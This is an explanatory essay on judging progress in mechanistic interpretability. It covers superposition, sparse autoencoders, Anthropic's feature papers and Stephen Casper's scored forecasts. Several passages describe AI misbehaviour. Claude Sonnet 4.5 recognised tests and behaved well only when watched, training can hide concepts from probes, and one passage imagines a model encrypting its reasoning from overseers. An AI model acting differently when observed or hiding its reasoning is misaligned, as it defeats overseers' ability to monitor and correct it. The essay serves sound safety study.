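# Moving goalposts in judging interpretability progress

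## What interpretability research tries to do, and what counts as moving the goalposts

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. This research is needed because nobody writes an AI model's inner workings by hand. Engineers train a network on huge amounts of data, and the training process adjusts billions of numerical settings. The resulting system can answer questions or write software, but its makers cannot simply look up how it does so. Many of the field's researchers hope that, with enough understanding, they could examine a model's internals to check whether it is deceiving its users, without having to trust its answers.

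Progress in interpretability research is hard to judge, and people who try to judge it often accuse each other of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard of success once the results are in. Critics say that the field's supporters announce a breakthrough and later settle for less, while supporters say that critics respond to every success by demanding a harder one. Deciding who is right requires a little technical vocabulary and a fairly strict definition of moving the goalposts.

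### Why a network is hard to read

A network processes an input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, often thousands, which researchers call activations. Each number corresponds roughly to one neuron. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can print these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean.

The obvious approach is to take one neuron at a time, show the network many inputs, and note what makes the neuron respond. This sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic and Harvard, describes neurons in an image-recognition network that clearly respond to curves. But it says that monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single concept, seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI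 Monosemanticity* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), an explanation for lay readers, mentions one in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

If single neurons do not represent concepts, combinations of neurons may. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Their activations are two numbers, which give the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and a concept could correspond to a direction on that sheet. Researchers call such a direction a feature. The same idea applies to a layer with thousands of neurons, where the directions lie in a space of thousands of dimensions.

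Elhage and colleagues explained the muddled neurons with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are each represented by an arrow of length 1 from a shared centre, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. To represent red, the network puts its point at the tip of the red arrow. A later layer that measures how far the point lies along the red arrow gets 1. Along green and blue it gets −0.5, but networks routinely cut negative numbers to zero, which removes both false readings. If the network represents red and green together by adding their arrows, the readings for both drop to 0.5. If it adds all three, the arrows cancel out and every reading is 0.

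So overlap causes little interference as long as the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training very small networks to represent five features of artificial data in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

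These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that perfectly separate features can still produce polysemantic neurons if the features' directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire went further, arguing in an October 2026 essay that superposition did not cause the early textbook examples at all (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *I Can See Everything*, 2026).

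### Three tools

Most of the disputes involve three tools. The first is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations with labelled examples. For example, they collect texts that are about cats and texts that are not, record the activations for each, and train the classifier to find a direction that separates the two groups. The researchers have to name the concept first, and the probe's accuracy depends on their examples. Astral Codex Ten noted in a 2026 guide to these methods that a model may represent cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor in different directions. A probe trained on one kind of text could miss the others.

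A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. They hope this separates overlapping concepts and gives each one its own unit. Each unit, or latent, is a candidate feature, and someone (now usually another AI model) has to look at the texts that activate it and guess what it stands for. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly. The difference is called the reconstruction error, and researchers came to disagree about how far a small error is evidence of understanding.

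A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change what it does. The best-known recent use concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Before its release, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, but the researchers then realised that the model had become much better at recognising tests. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Nanda, 2025), they computed the difference between the activations for prompts like "you're in a test" and those for prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted this vector while the model ran. Nanda's team (2025) reports in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that the model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

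Results from these tools support claims of very different strengths. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of what the network computes. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, because a network can contain information it never uses. To support a claim near the top, researchers must intervene on the feature and measure how the behaviour changes. "We found the deception feature" could express a claim at either end of this scale, and this ambiguity is one way a standard can change without anyone intending it.

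### Two aims

Interpretability researchers have different aims. In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, states the older and larger one, "to fully understand how neural networks work". Gao gives two reasons for it. First, a model's behaviour often fits several explanations, especially if the model is scheming, and only examining the mechanism can distinguish them. Second, people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. Gao compares this to fixing software with a debugger rather than changing settings until the fault goes away.

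The other aim is to build tools that help with particular safety tasks, even if the understanding behind them is partial. Nanda's team announced in December 2025 that it had switched from the first aim to this one. It now starts from a real goal, such as making sure that future models do not behave well merely because they know they are being tested. Since nobody can test a future model, the team looks for a proxy task, which is a measurable task that stands in for the goal and that researchers can do today. Then it tries the simplest method that might work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups, leaves room for both aims by treating problems with the methods separately from problems in applying them to specific goals.

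The same result can be a major success under one aim and almost no progress under the other. The steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a broken safety test on one of the leading models of its time, which meets the second aim. But it explained almost nothing about how the model recognises a test, so someone who holds the first aim can accept that the repair worked and still see no progress. Nanda concluded that the years spent pursuing near-complete understanding had been no use here, while subtracting one set of numbers from another had worked.

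Another difficulty with the first aim is that nobody has defined it. Gao concedes that there is no watertight definition of full understanding, but thinks the field can manage without one by adopting stricter measures over time. He writes that the strictest measures available give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers use weaker ones for now. A commenter on the essay challenged him by considering what full understanding could mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, the commenter argued, it is impossible because no human can hold that much detail. If it means answering one question at a time, with plenty of time for each, the person still has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn the answer. If good but fallible arguments are enough, the commenter saw little reason to keep calling the project ambitious.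 The commenter was debating definitions and nobody had changed the standard, but the exchange shows how much a standard could change while keeping the same name.

### What makes the hard problems hard

In these debates, "the hard problems" usually means finding flaws under some combination of three conditions: nobody has told the researchers what to look for, the model may be hiding the flaw, and the methods must still work on more capable models.

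The first condition rules out much impressive work. A probe for deception can only find what its makers thought to label. Nanda distinguishes cases where researchers roughly know which concept they want to detect from cases where they have no idea what is going on and need hypotheses they would not have thought of. A method's success in the first kind of case is weak evidence that it will work in the second.

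A model can hide things from its overseers without planning to. If developers penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects a concept that helps it earn reward, training can shift the concept to a direction the probe does not cover, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score came from recognising the tests. One reader of Gao's essay described the extreme case, a model that passes every test of its behaviour while encrypting its reasoning so that its overseers cannot read it.

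The third condition worries the more pessimistic writers most. Nate Soares (2022), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that many of a system's safety properties are likely to break when its capabilities jump, and calls this a "hard bit" of the alignment problem. In *A central AI alignment problem*, from the same year, he predicts that once systems begin to work well in domains far beyond their training, their alignment will fail to carry over. On this view, even if a method works on every existing model, that doesn't show it will work after a jump in capabilities.

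The hard problems are unusually prone to disputes about standards because their final test lies in the future. Every result today is therefore a result on some stand-in, which can mislead. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. Researchers ought to replace a stand-in that turns out to be that bad, though to outsiders this looks a lot like moving a goalpost.

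### A record with four parts

The phrase comes from sport, where shifting the posts in the middle of a match favours one side. In an argument, a person can shift them in either direction: further away, to deny someone else a success, or closer, to claim one. Deciding whether it has happened takes four pieces of information:

1. the standard stated beforehand, with its date and the name of the person or group that stated it;
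2. the result;
3. the standard that the same person or group applied afterwards;
4. whether they announced the change and gave reasons.

A goalpost has moved when the third entry differs from the first and the fourth is empty.

Suppose Anna tells her family in January that by June she will read a Spanish newspaper without a dictionary. Her brother says he will be impressed if she can even order dinner in Spanish. In June she still looks up ten words a page, but says she has succeeded because she gets the gist. She also orders dinner in Spanish, and her brother says she is only using memorised phrases. Both have moved the goalposts, Anna by lowering her standard and her brother by raising his. If Anna had told everyone in April that newspapers were a poor test of what she wanted and that she would aim for a ten-minute conversation instead, she would have revised her standard openly. An aunt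 who said from the start that only fluency counts would not be moving the goalposts by remaining unimpressed in June.

Open revision is a normal part of research. Gao expects that as researchers improve on today's measures, they will find flaws in them and need new ones. When Nanda's team announced its change of aim, a long-standing critic of the field thanked Nanda in the comments and added: "Most people pivot quietly." Announcing a change does not mean the old target was met. The old standard remains in the first entry, and the reasons for dropping it may be poor. Those reasons deserve more trust if they were given before the result was known.

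The aunt's case is easy to overlook when people talk about a whole field. Astral Codex Ten's short history of interpretability describes high spirits after a breakthrough in 2023 and everyone "confused and miserable" by 2024–2025. That may well be a fair summary of the mood, but it reads as if one person had kept changing their mind. Gao and Nanda hold different standards, so a supporter who quotes one of them in a good year and the other in a bad year has not shown that either moved the goalposts. This is why the first and third entries must name the same person.

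The first entry is sometimes a problem because the goal was vague. Anthropic has attached a date, 2027, to one of its public goals for interpretability, but many hopes for the field have come with neither a date nor a threshold for success. In those cases, nobody can say whether the standard moved, because it was never fixed. The eight cases that follow run from 2023 to December 2026, and each gets the same four entries where the people involved left enough information to fill them in.

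## Monosemantic features: a problem declared mostly solved, then a longer list of problems

The first case concerns superposition, which Anthropic's interpretability team saw in 2023 as the main obstacle to understanding language models. On 24 May that year, the team's research lead, Chris Olah, wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that the team was "focused on trying to resolve the challenge of superposition" and described what might become possible if it succeeded.

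Some of these hopes were scientific. Researchers had found that features in image-recognition networks come in orderly families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles. Olah expected language models to have a similar order, hidden by superposition. If researchers could separate the overlapping features, they might move on from studying single features to studying larger structures, as anatomists move from small veins to organs.

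The largest hope concerned safety. Testing can't establish a claim like "this model will never lie", because the claim covers every input the model could receive. A complete set of features would at least give researchers a finite list to work through. Olah called this idea "vague, highly speculative" and thought it might work only if the field also solved scalability, the problem of turning many small findings into an account of a whole model.

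In its 2022 work on toy networks, the team had already defined "solving superposition" fairly exactly, as any method that lets researchers enumerate all of a network's features. Nobody set a date for meeting this standard, but because it requires all the features, a result can clearly fall short of it.

### Four thousand features in a one-layer model

On 4 October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published the team's first big result, *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a tiny language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They had considered a cleaner approach, training a model without superposition, but they gave it up and explained why with a small example.

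Getting rid of superposition would not guarantee monosemantic neurons. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off. Its text comes in four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, so it favours a neuron that mixes two concepts, even though this network has no superposition.

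So they left the model as it was and trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activations. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents, which Anthropic's papers call features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. The paper sets three conditions for a useful result. People must be able to describe what activates each feature, its effect on the model's output must fit that description, and the features together must account for a significant part of what the layer does.

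One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded so specifically to Arabic. The closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

Bricken and colleagues admitted that they had picked this example because it was easy to check. To learn about more typical features, co-author Adam Jermyn rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered weak activations as well as strong ones, since many muddled neurons look clean if you only examine the texts that activate them most. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant that Jermyn could not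 form a guess.

Ratings from one person who is also an author are weak evidence, but the gap was very large, and automated ratings by Anthropic's model Claude showed a gap in the same direction. Neel Nanda, then commenting as an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. He also found that more than half of his features hardly ever activated, and that almost all of these were really the same feature, which he could not interpret.

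The third condition was harder to judge. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt versions, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to its predictions, but they warned that this number could be misleading.

The results also made it less clear what a complete list of features would be. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 features had three: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Larger autoencoders split the concept further. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small set of features is a coarse summary of a finer one. They conceded that there may be no correct number of features. If there isn't, a complete list has no definite meaning.

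Anthropic's public announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, was more confident. In it, Anthropic wrote that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". The paper made the weaker claim that much of the field's work would now depend on engineering and scale. It also warned of two problems that the announcement didn't mention. Even if autoencoders fully solved superposition, at least one other fundamental barrier, scaling the analysis to whole models, would remain. Superposition in the network's attention layers might also become a bottleneck.

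### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

By January 2024 the team had extracted features from models with billions of parameters. In that month's informal research notes, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team reported that since its earliest experiments it had kept finding interpretable features, but no clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had found them all.

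The full paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), followed on 21 May. It applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic was then selling. The researchers trained three autoencoders on a layer halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, 65% of the features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

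The most famous of these responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

The researchers examined a feature for errors in computer code more carefully. It responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, to similar bugs in two other programming languages, and to other mistakes such as dividing by zero, but not to typos in English prose. When the researchers forced it on while Claude read correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on faulty code, Claude predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model does and doesn't merely respond to patterns in the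 text.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reported features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned readers not to infer much from the fact that they exist. A model trained on many stories about liars will probably have features for lying, whether or not the model itself lies.

The test most relevant to the 2022 standard checked whether the set of features was complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. Templeton and colleagues estimated that they would need around a billion working features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much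 more computing power than training Claude had.

So the paper answered its question of whether the method would work at all on a large commercial model. It acknowledged that it came nowhere near enumerating all the features.

### The next five hurdles

Two months later, in the July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah took stock. A year earlier, he wrote, he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, followed by scalability and then, a long way behind, superposition in attention. Since then the field had made "very significant progress" on superposition. He now saw five more hurdles:

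1. **Missing features.** Autoencoders find only some of a model's features.
2. **Cross-layer superposition.** A model may smear one feature across several layers, so an autoencoder trained on a single layer may find only part of it.
3. **Attention superposition.** Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another. A model may spread one job over several heads and give each head parts of several jobs.
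4. **Interference weights.** Because features overlap, the network's numerical settings seem to connect features that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers have to separate these accidental connections from the ones that do real work.
5. **Zooming out.** Nobody could take in a diagram of millions of features and their connections, so researchers need a way to describe the model at a larger scale.

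The final challenge, after all these, would be to understand the network. Olah was still optimistic, because researchers had hardly explored some of these problems and there might be easy gains. They could also work on several at once, whereas superposition had often held up everything that depended on solving it.

Two of the five come from the list he says he would have given a year earlier, since zooming out is scalability under another name. The other three are additions. Templeton and colleagues had described all five in May, in the same paper that reported the success, and the January notes had already mentioned cross-layer superposition, so he didn't produce the additions in July to explain away a disappointment.

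At least one problem persisted. In July 2025, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) called interference weights a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general. Anthropic had by then turned to tracing how a model handles one example at a time, and the paper gave avoiding this problem as the main reason.

### How much is missing

In a second note in the July edition, Olah tried to estimate the size of the first hurdle. The team had found features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah presumed that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places. This suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million or so the team had found, and probably more.

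He compared these rare features to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see directly but know by its effects. The autoencoder found the most common features first. He wrote that features rarer than some level might be impossible to find without a major breakthrough.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. The May paper points out that a model can also identify something by combining broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. If Claude stores coffee shops this way, far fewer features are missing.

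But if Olah was right that some features are permanently out of reach, that seriously weakens the original safety hope. Promising that a model will never lie depended on having a complete set of features, and rare bad behaviour might originate in a rare feature.

### A new definition of "linear"

The third note changed a definition. The team's work on superposition relied on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its 2022 wording was that each feature is a direction. Engels and colleagues, who were outside researchers, then reported features that need more than one dimension, such as days of the week. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is hard to regard the days as seven separate directions.

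Olah responded that the old definition had conflated two claims, that every feature is one-dimensional and that features are linear in the mathematical sense. Linearity means that the model represents two features together by adding them, and represents a stronger version of a feature by scaling it up. He kept linearity and dropped the requirement that features be one-dimensional. Under the new definition, the days of the week can form a loop, as long as the whole loop shrinks towards zero when the feature weakens.

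He defended the change openly. "Definitions can and should change and be fluid in research," he wrote, and recommended *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in which an imaginary class debates a theorem about solid shapes and keeps revising its terms as pupils find counterexamples. Lakatos did not approve of every such revision, and used the term "monster-barring" for redefining a word merely to exclude an awkward case.

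Olah's revised definition includes the awkward case but still rules some things out. If it fit every finding, it would be no better than the old one. The team had already seen an example of what it excludes. The January notes describe a neuron in a small model that the researchers had deliberately restricted. The neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the letter "m" in "diplomacy", so increasing its strength changed its meaning entirely. If features in ordinary models worked like this, Olah's hypothesis would be false, and he wrote that the field would have to go "back to the drawing board".

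There is also some evidence that the team had never been firmly committed to one-dimensional features. Olah admitted that the 2022 paper had promised an appendix on multidimensional features, which the team never published, and Bricken and colleagues had raised the possibility in October 2023. Still, he called the old definition confusing rather than wrong, although the new evidence contradicted the 2022 wording, taken literally. Some critics went further and doubted that models are built out of features at all. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, argued this in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

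### "Resolved"

Some people outside the field concluded simply that the problem was solved. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a committee of Britain's House of Lords, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raised the common worry that AI models are black boxes and said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". A letter to President Biden in early November 2023 made the same claim, and its signatories included the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack.

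The claim was false, and people argued over who was to blame. The researcher Stephen Casper (scasper) wrote in *EIS XIII* (2024), a post from the day the Claude 3 Sonnet paper came out, that the paper had underperformed his expectations. He also suggested that the way Anthropic promoted its research had led to the firm's claim.

Cody Rushing, a commenter, thought this unfair. He pointed out that Olah had told the New York Times there were "lots of other challenges ahead", even though "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Nanda agreed with Rushing and accused the firm of telling "bald faced lies to major governments". Another commenter on *EIS XIII* reported that Carmack said he had not proofread the letter, and that he and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz had since admitted the claim was false.

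Casper accepted that Rushing's and Nanda's points were basically fair, but asked where the misconception had come from. He thought statements like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to it. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, commented that people systematically overrated the team's work and that the team could do more to prevent this.

The statement Casper quoted is probably not the source of the firm's claim, because it comes from the May 2024 paper, published about six months after the letter to Biden. The October 2023 announcement, with its line about engineering rather than science, is a more plausible source. But even that announcement described a small model and presented larger ones as the next challenge. The firm's sentence doesn't name any research, so its connection to Anthropic is a guess. Anthropic may have contributed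 to the mistake, but the firm itself chose the word "resolved".

### The four entries

Anthropic's team made three claims that can go into the record separately.

| | Standard or claim beforehand | Result | Standard or claim afterwards | Announced, with reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving superposition | Enumerate all features (2022) | Millions of features, with perhaps a hundred times more missing | "Very significant progress"; missing features become a separate hurdle (July 2024) | Partly |
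| What stands in the way | Mainly engineering (October 2023) | The method works on Claude 3 Sonnet | Some problems are fundamental and need new research (May 2024) | No |
| Linear representation | Each feature is a direction (2022) | Some features need several dimensions | Features add and scale, whatever their dimension (July 2024) | Yes |

The longer list of problems is mostly normal progress. Olah stated his old priorities next to his new ones, and the team had named every new problem before he called it the next one to solve. Researchers who get past one problem can be expected to see the next ones more clearly. The linear representation hypothesis was weakened, but the change was made openly.

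The meaning of "superposition" did shift, however. By the 2022 standard, a method that misses most of a model's features has not solved superposition. In July 2024, Olah counted the missing features as a further problem that remained after the progress on superposition. The amount of work left was the same, but the original problem looked closer to solved. He didn't point out this change, but it probably misled few readers of the notes, since he listed missing features as a problem and estimated their number in the same edition.

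The clearest lapse concerns the line about engineering. It was a forecast, not a standard for success, but it gave the public a sense of how much difficulty remained. Eight months later Templeton and colleagues wrote of "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research", and neither they nor Olah in July explained what had happened to the earlier view. By the definition used here, that is a moved goalpost, though an unusual one, because the team moved it further from itself.

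## Ten predictions made before Anthropic's 2024 paper

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before Anthropic published its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Stephen Casper posted a list of ten things that the company's next sparse autoencoder paper might do, with a probability for each. He graded the list in *EIS XIII* the day the paper came out. Critics of interpretability seldom write down their standard before they see the result, so this case can be checked more closely than most.

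The full wording of the predictions is in the description of the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The table shortens it and adds Casper's verdicts, the points under his scoring rule, and the squared error of each forecast.

| | What the paper might contain | Probability | Done? | Points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
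| 1 | People look at the inputs that activate a latent and judge whether they make sense together | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Researchers pick latents that look interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task, such as debugging | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 4 | Fine-tuning the model through the autoencoder, and beating LoRA, a standard cheap method | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
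| 5 | "Passive scoping": with the autoencoder inserted, the model loses abilities that the autoencoder's training data never called on | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was represented in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new flaw that was not represented there | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | Using high reconstruction error to detect anomalies, such as prompts that get round a model's safeguards | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
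| 9 | Training the model to behave well while researchers disturb its latents | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | Making arbitrary edits to the model, not ones chosen because a suitable latent turned up | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| | **Total** | **3.74 expected** | **3** | **−0.74** | **0.2226** |

### Proof of concept and competitive result

Casper separated the first three predictions from the rest. He wrote that all three had already happened in earlier research, and that none of them would show that autoencoders were useful "in a way that is competitive with other techniques".

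A proof of concept shows that a method can do a type of task at all, using an example the researchers are free to choose to suit it, while a competitive result shows that the method performs comparably to the alternatives on a task somebody wants done. Casper named the alternative for several items below the line. Fixing a harmful behaviour (item 6) would have to compete with screening the training data, and an anomaly detector (item 8) would have to beat an ordinary, non-sparse autoencoder.

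Casper modeled item 3 on a study he admired, and that study shows why this matters. Marks and colleagues had taken a classifier that sorted biographies by profession but relied partly on gender. They used an autoencoder to find and remove the gender signal, without needing any examples in which gender didn't predict profession. Researchers later found that just deleting the gendered words from the biographies also worked well. The experiment still shows that autoencoders can do this kind of debugging, but it's now much weaker evidence that anyone needs them for it.

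Baselines also matter to people who care only about the science. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, point out that there is no ground truth for the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check directly whether an interpretation of a latent is correct. Improving on existing methods in practical tasks would be indirect evidence that autoencoders had found something real.

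Whether a method meets a competitive standard depends on the task. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) distinguishes acting on concepts that researchers already know, where autoencoders had lost to simple baselines, from discovering concepts they don't know, where autoencoders looked more promising. Most of Casper's last seven items involve fine-tuning, editing or detection. Only item 7 clearly requires a discovery, and a very demanding one.

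### What a score of −0.74 measures

Under Casper's rule, a paper scores 1 − p for each item it achieves and −p for each item it doesn't, where p is the probability he gave that item. Every item subtracts p, and each achieved item adds 1. So the total is the number of items achieved minus the sum of the probabilities, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

The 3.74 is the number of achievements Casper expected on average, so the score measures the paper against one forecaster's expectations. A more pessimistic critic who agreed with him about the first three items but gave each of the others a 1% chance would have expected 2.81 achievements, and the same paper would have scored +0.19. A commenter called sanxiyn compared the score to a share price, which can fall after a profitable year if investors had expected more.

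The score also depends on which items were on the list. Casper wrote in advance that items 4 and 5 wouldn't really be interpretability even if they worked. The paper lost 0.40 points for not including them, and it would have scored −0.34 if they hadn't been on the list.

The shortfall that disappointed him was also unsurprising given his own probabilities. If the items are independent, those probabilities imply a 33% chance that the paper would do none of the last seven (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95).

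Casper reported the score alongside a serious accusation. He was beginning to worry that "safety washing", meaning research that serves mainly to make a company look responsible, explained Anthropic's recent approach better than practical safety work did. The score adds very little to his other grounds for this worry, which included the company's publicity and the lack of outside peer review.

The Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, is the usual way to judge the forecasts themselves. An achieved item counts as 1 and a missed one as 0. Item 3 had a probability of 0.8 and happened, so its squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. The ten squared errors add up to 0.2226, so the Brier score is about 0.022.

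A perfect score is zero, and giving every item a 50% chance scores 0.25. A forecaster who knew that exactly three items would happen, but not which, and gave each a 30% chance would score 0.21. Casper's forecasts were very good, although the list made this easier because the first three items were routine and several of the others were unlikely. The paper disappointed him even though he had correctly predicted it item by item.

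### The replies

In *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Casper's post was a useful corrective for overexcited people but held the paper to an unreasonable standard. Casper was asking whether the technique beats the alternatives in practice, while Anthropic was asking whether it works and what it can do. Mowshowitz thought the missing items, especially item 6, would have been good to have, but wrote that "at some point you need to ship".

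Chris Leong, commenting on Casper's post, argued that scaling was itself an important result. He could have imagined the technique working either worse or better on larger models. He added that independent researchers could run some of the experiments on Casper's list, but not the scaling experiment. A commenter on *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* also thought scale was the whole point, and called it unproductive to fault the paper for not proving usefulness if that wasn't its goal.

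This is a good objection to the score. Anthropic got no credit on any of the ten items for getting the method to work on a large commercial model, which was the most expensive thing it did and the hardest for anyone else to repeat. It's a weaker objection to Casper's complaint about baselines, because the paper could have included them. Aaron Scher, another commenter, suggested measuring whether turning down the latents for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) changed the model's results on existing sycophancy tests. He also looked at texts that only weakly activated a latent for AI risk and found some that were plainly about AI risk. Scher admitted that he had hand-picked his example, but if it is typical, a monitor that responds only to strong activations would miss a lot.

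Zack M. Davis asked whether steering the model wasn't already a practical task, since steering with latents that the autoencoder finds by itself might avoid some of the failures of training on human ratings. Casper agreed that the steering experiments were good and said they were why he had counted item 3, but saw two problems.

First, the experiments were "under a streetlight", a reference to the old joke about the man who looks for his keys where the light is best. Anthropic found some latents and then showed the edits that those latents made possible. Casper wanted researchers to choose a list of edits first and then try to make them, for example by taking the list from an earlier paper on editing models. Second, Anthropic hadn't compared its edits with those from any other method. Casper conceded that a fair comparison would be hard, since an autoencoder requires a lot of computing power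 up front, but still thought one was needed.

Casper also graded his own forecast, and one of his decisions determined whether the total was positive or negative. On 5 May, item 6 was finding and manually fixing a harmful behaviour. He noted that this "would be a win" but would have to compete with data screening to be useful. When he graded the list, he described item 6 as *competitively* finding and removing a harmful behaviour, and said that the paper definitely hadn't done it.

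Anthropic had arguably done item 6 without the adverb. When a user asked Claude to forget something, Claude would normally go along with it, which is dishonest because Claude can't forget on request. The researchers tried to correct this by turning up a latent for openness and honesty. Mowshowitz found the example odd, and a strict judge might not call the behaviour harmful. But if item 6 counts, the total becomes 4 − 3.74 = +0.26, and the paper beat expectations instead of falling short. The forecasts would still score well, with the Brier score rising only to 0.072.

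This change is closer to careless drafting than to a moved goalpost. Casper applied the same ten items before and after, and his later standard differs from his first only in that word. He didn't announce the change, but the later wording matches his statement on 5 May that the items below the line were there to test for competitive results.

### A second attempt, and a bet

The list had strengths as a preregistration. Casper published it before the paper, put numbers on his predictions, said which results would leave him unimpressed, and named some of the baselines. Anthropic's defenders therefore could not say that he had invented the demand for baselines after the paper came out.

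A preregistration is normally a commitment by the people who run the experiment, but Anthropic's researchers had never agreed that these ten things were the aims of their paper. With sixteen days to go, they had little chance of adding them. Casper also didn't say how many items the paper had to achieve to count as good, and there was no independent judge to settle cases like item 6.

In October 2024, Casper made eight new predictions about the next autoencoder paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This time, every prediction specified that the result had to be competitive with suitable baselines. He was also more hopeful, giving a 60% chance to a competitive fix for a harmful behaviour represented in the training data, though he had given only 25% to the looser version in May. Neel Nanda had opened a prediction market on whether autoencoders would beat baselines on a practical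 task within a year, and Casper thought its 63% probability was too low.

A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that predictions about "the next paper" were fragile, because the team would probably publish good results on any one of the eight items alone. The probabilities should therefore have added up to well under 100%, but Casper's added up to 165%. The same objection applies to the May list, which penalised Anthropic for every experiment it might have saved for another paper. The team member recommended predicting what would happen by a fixed date instead. Casper agreed that this had some merit, and promised not to complain too much if the next paper did only one thing but did it really well.

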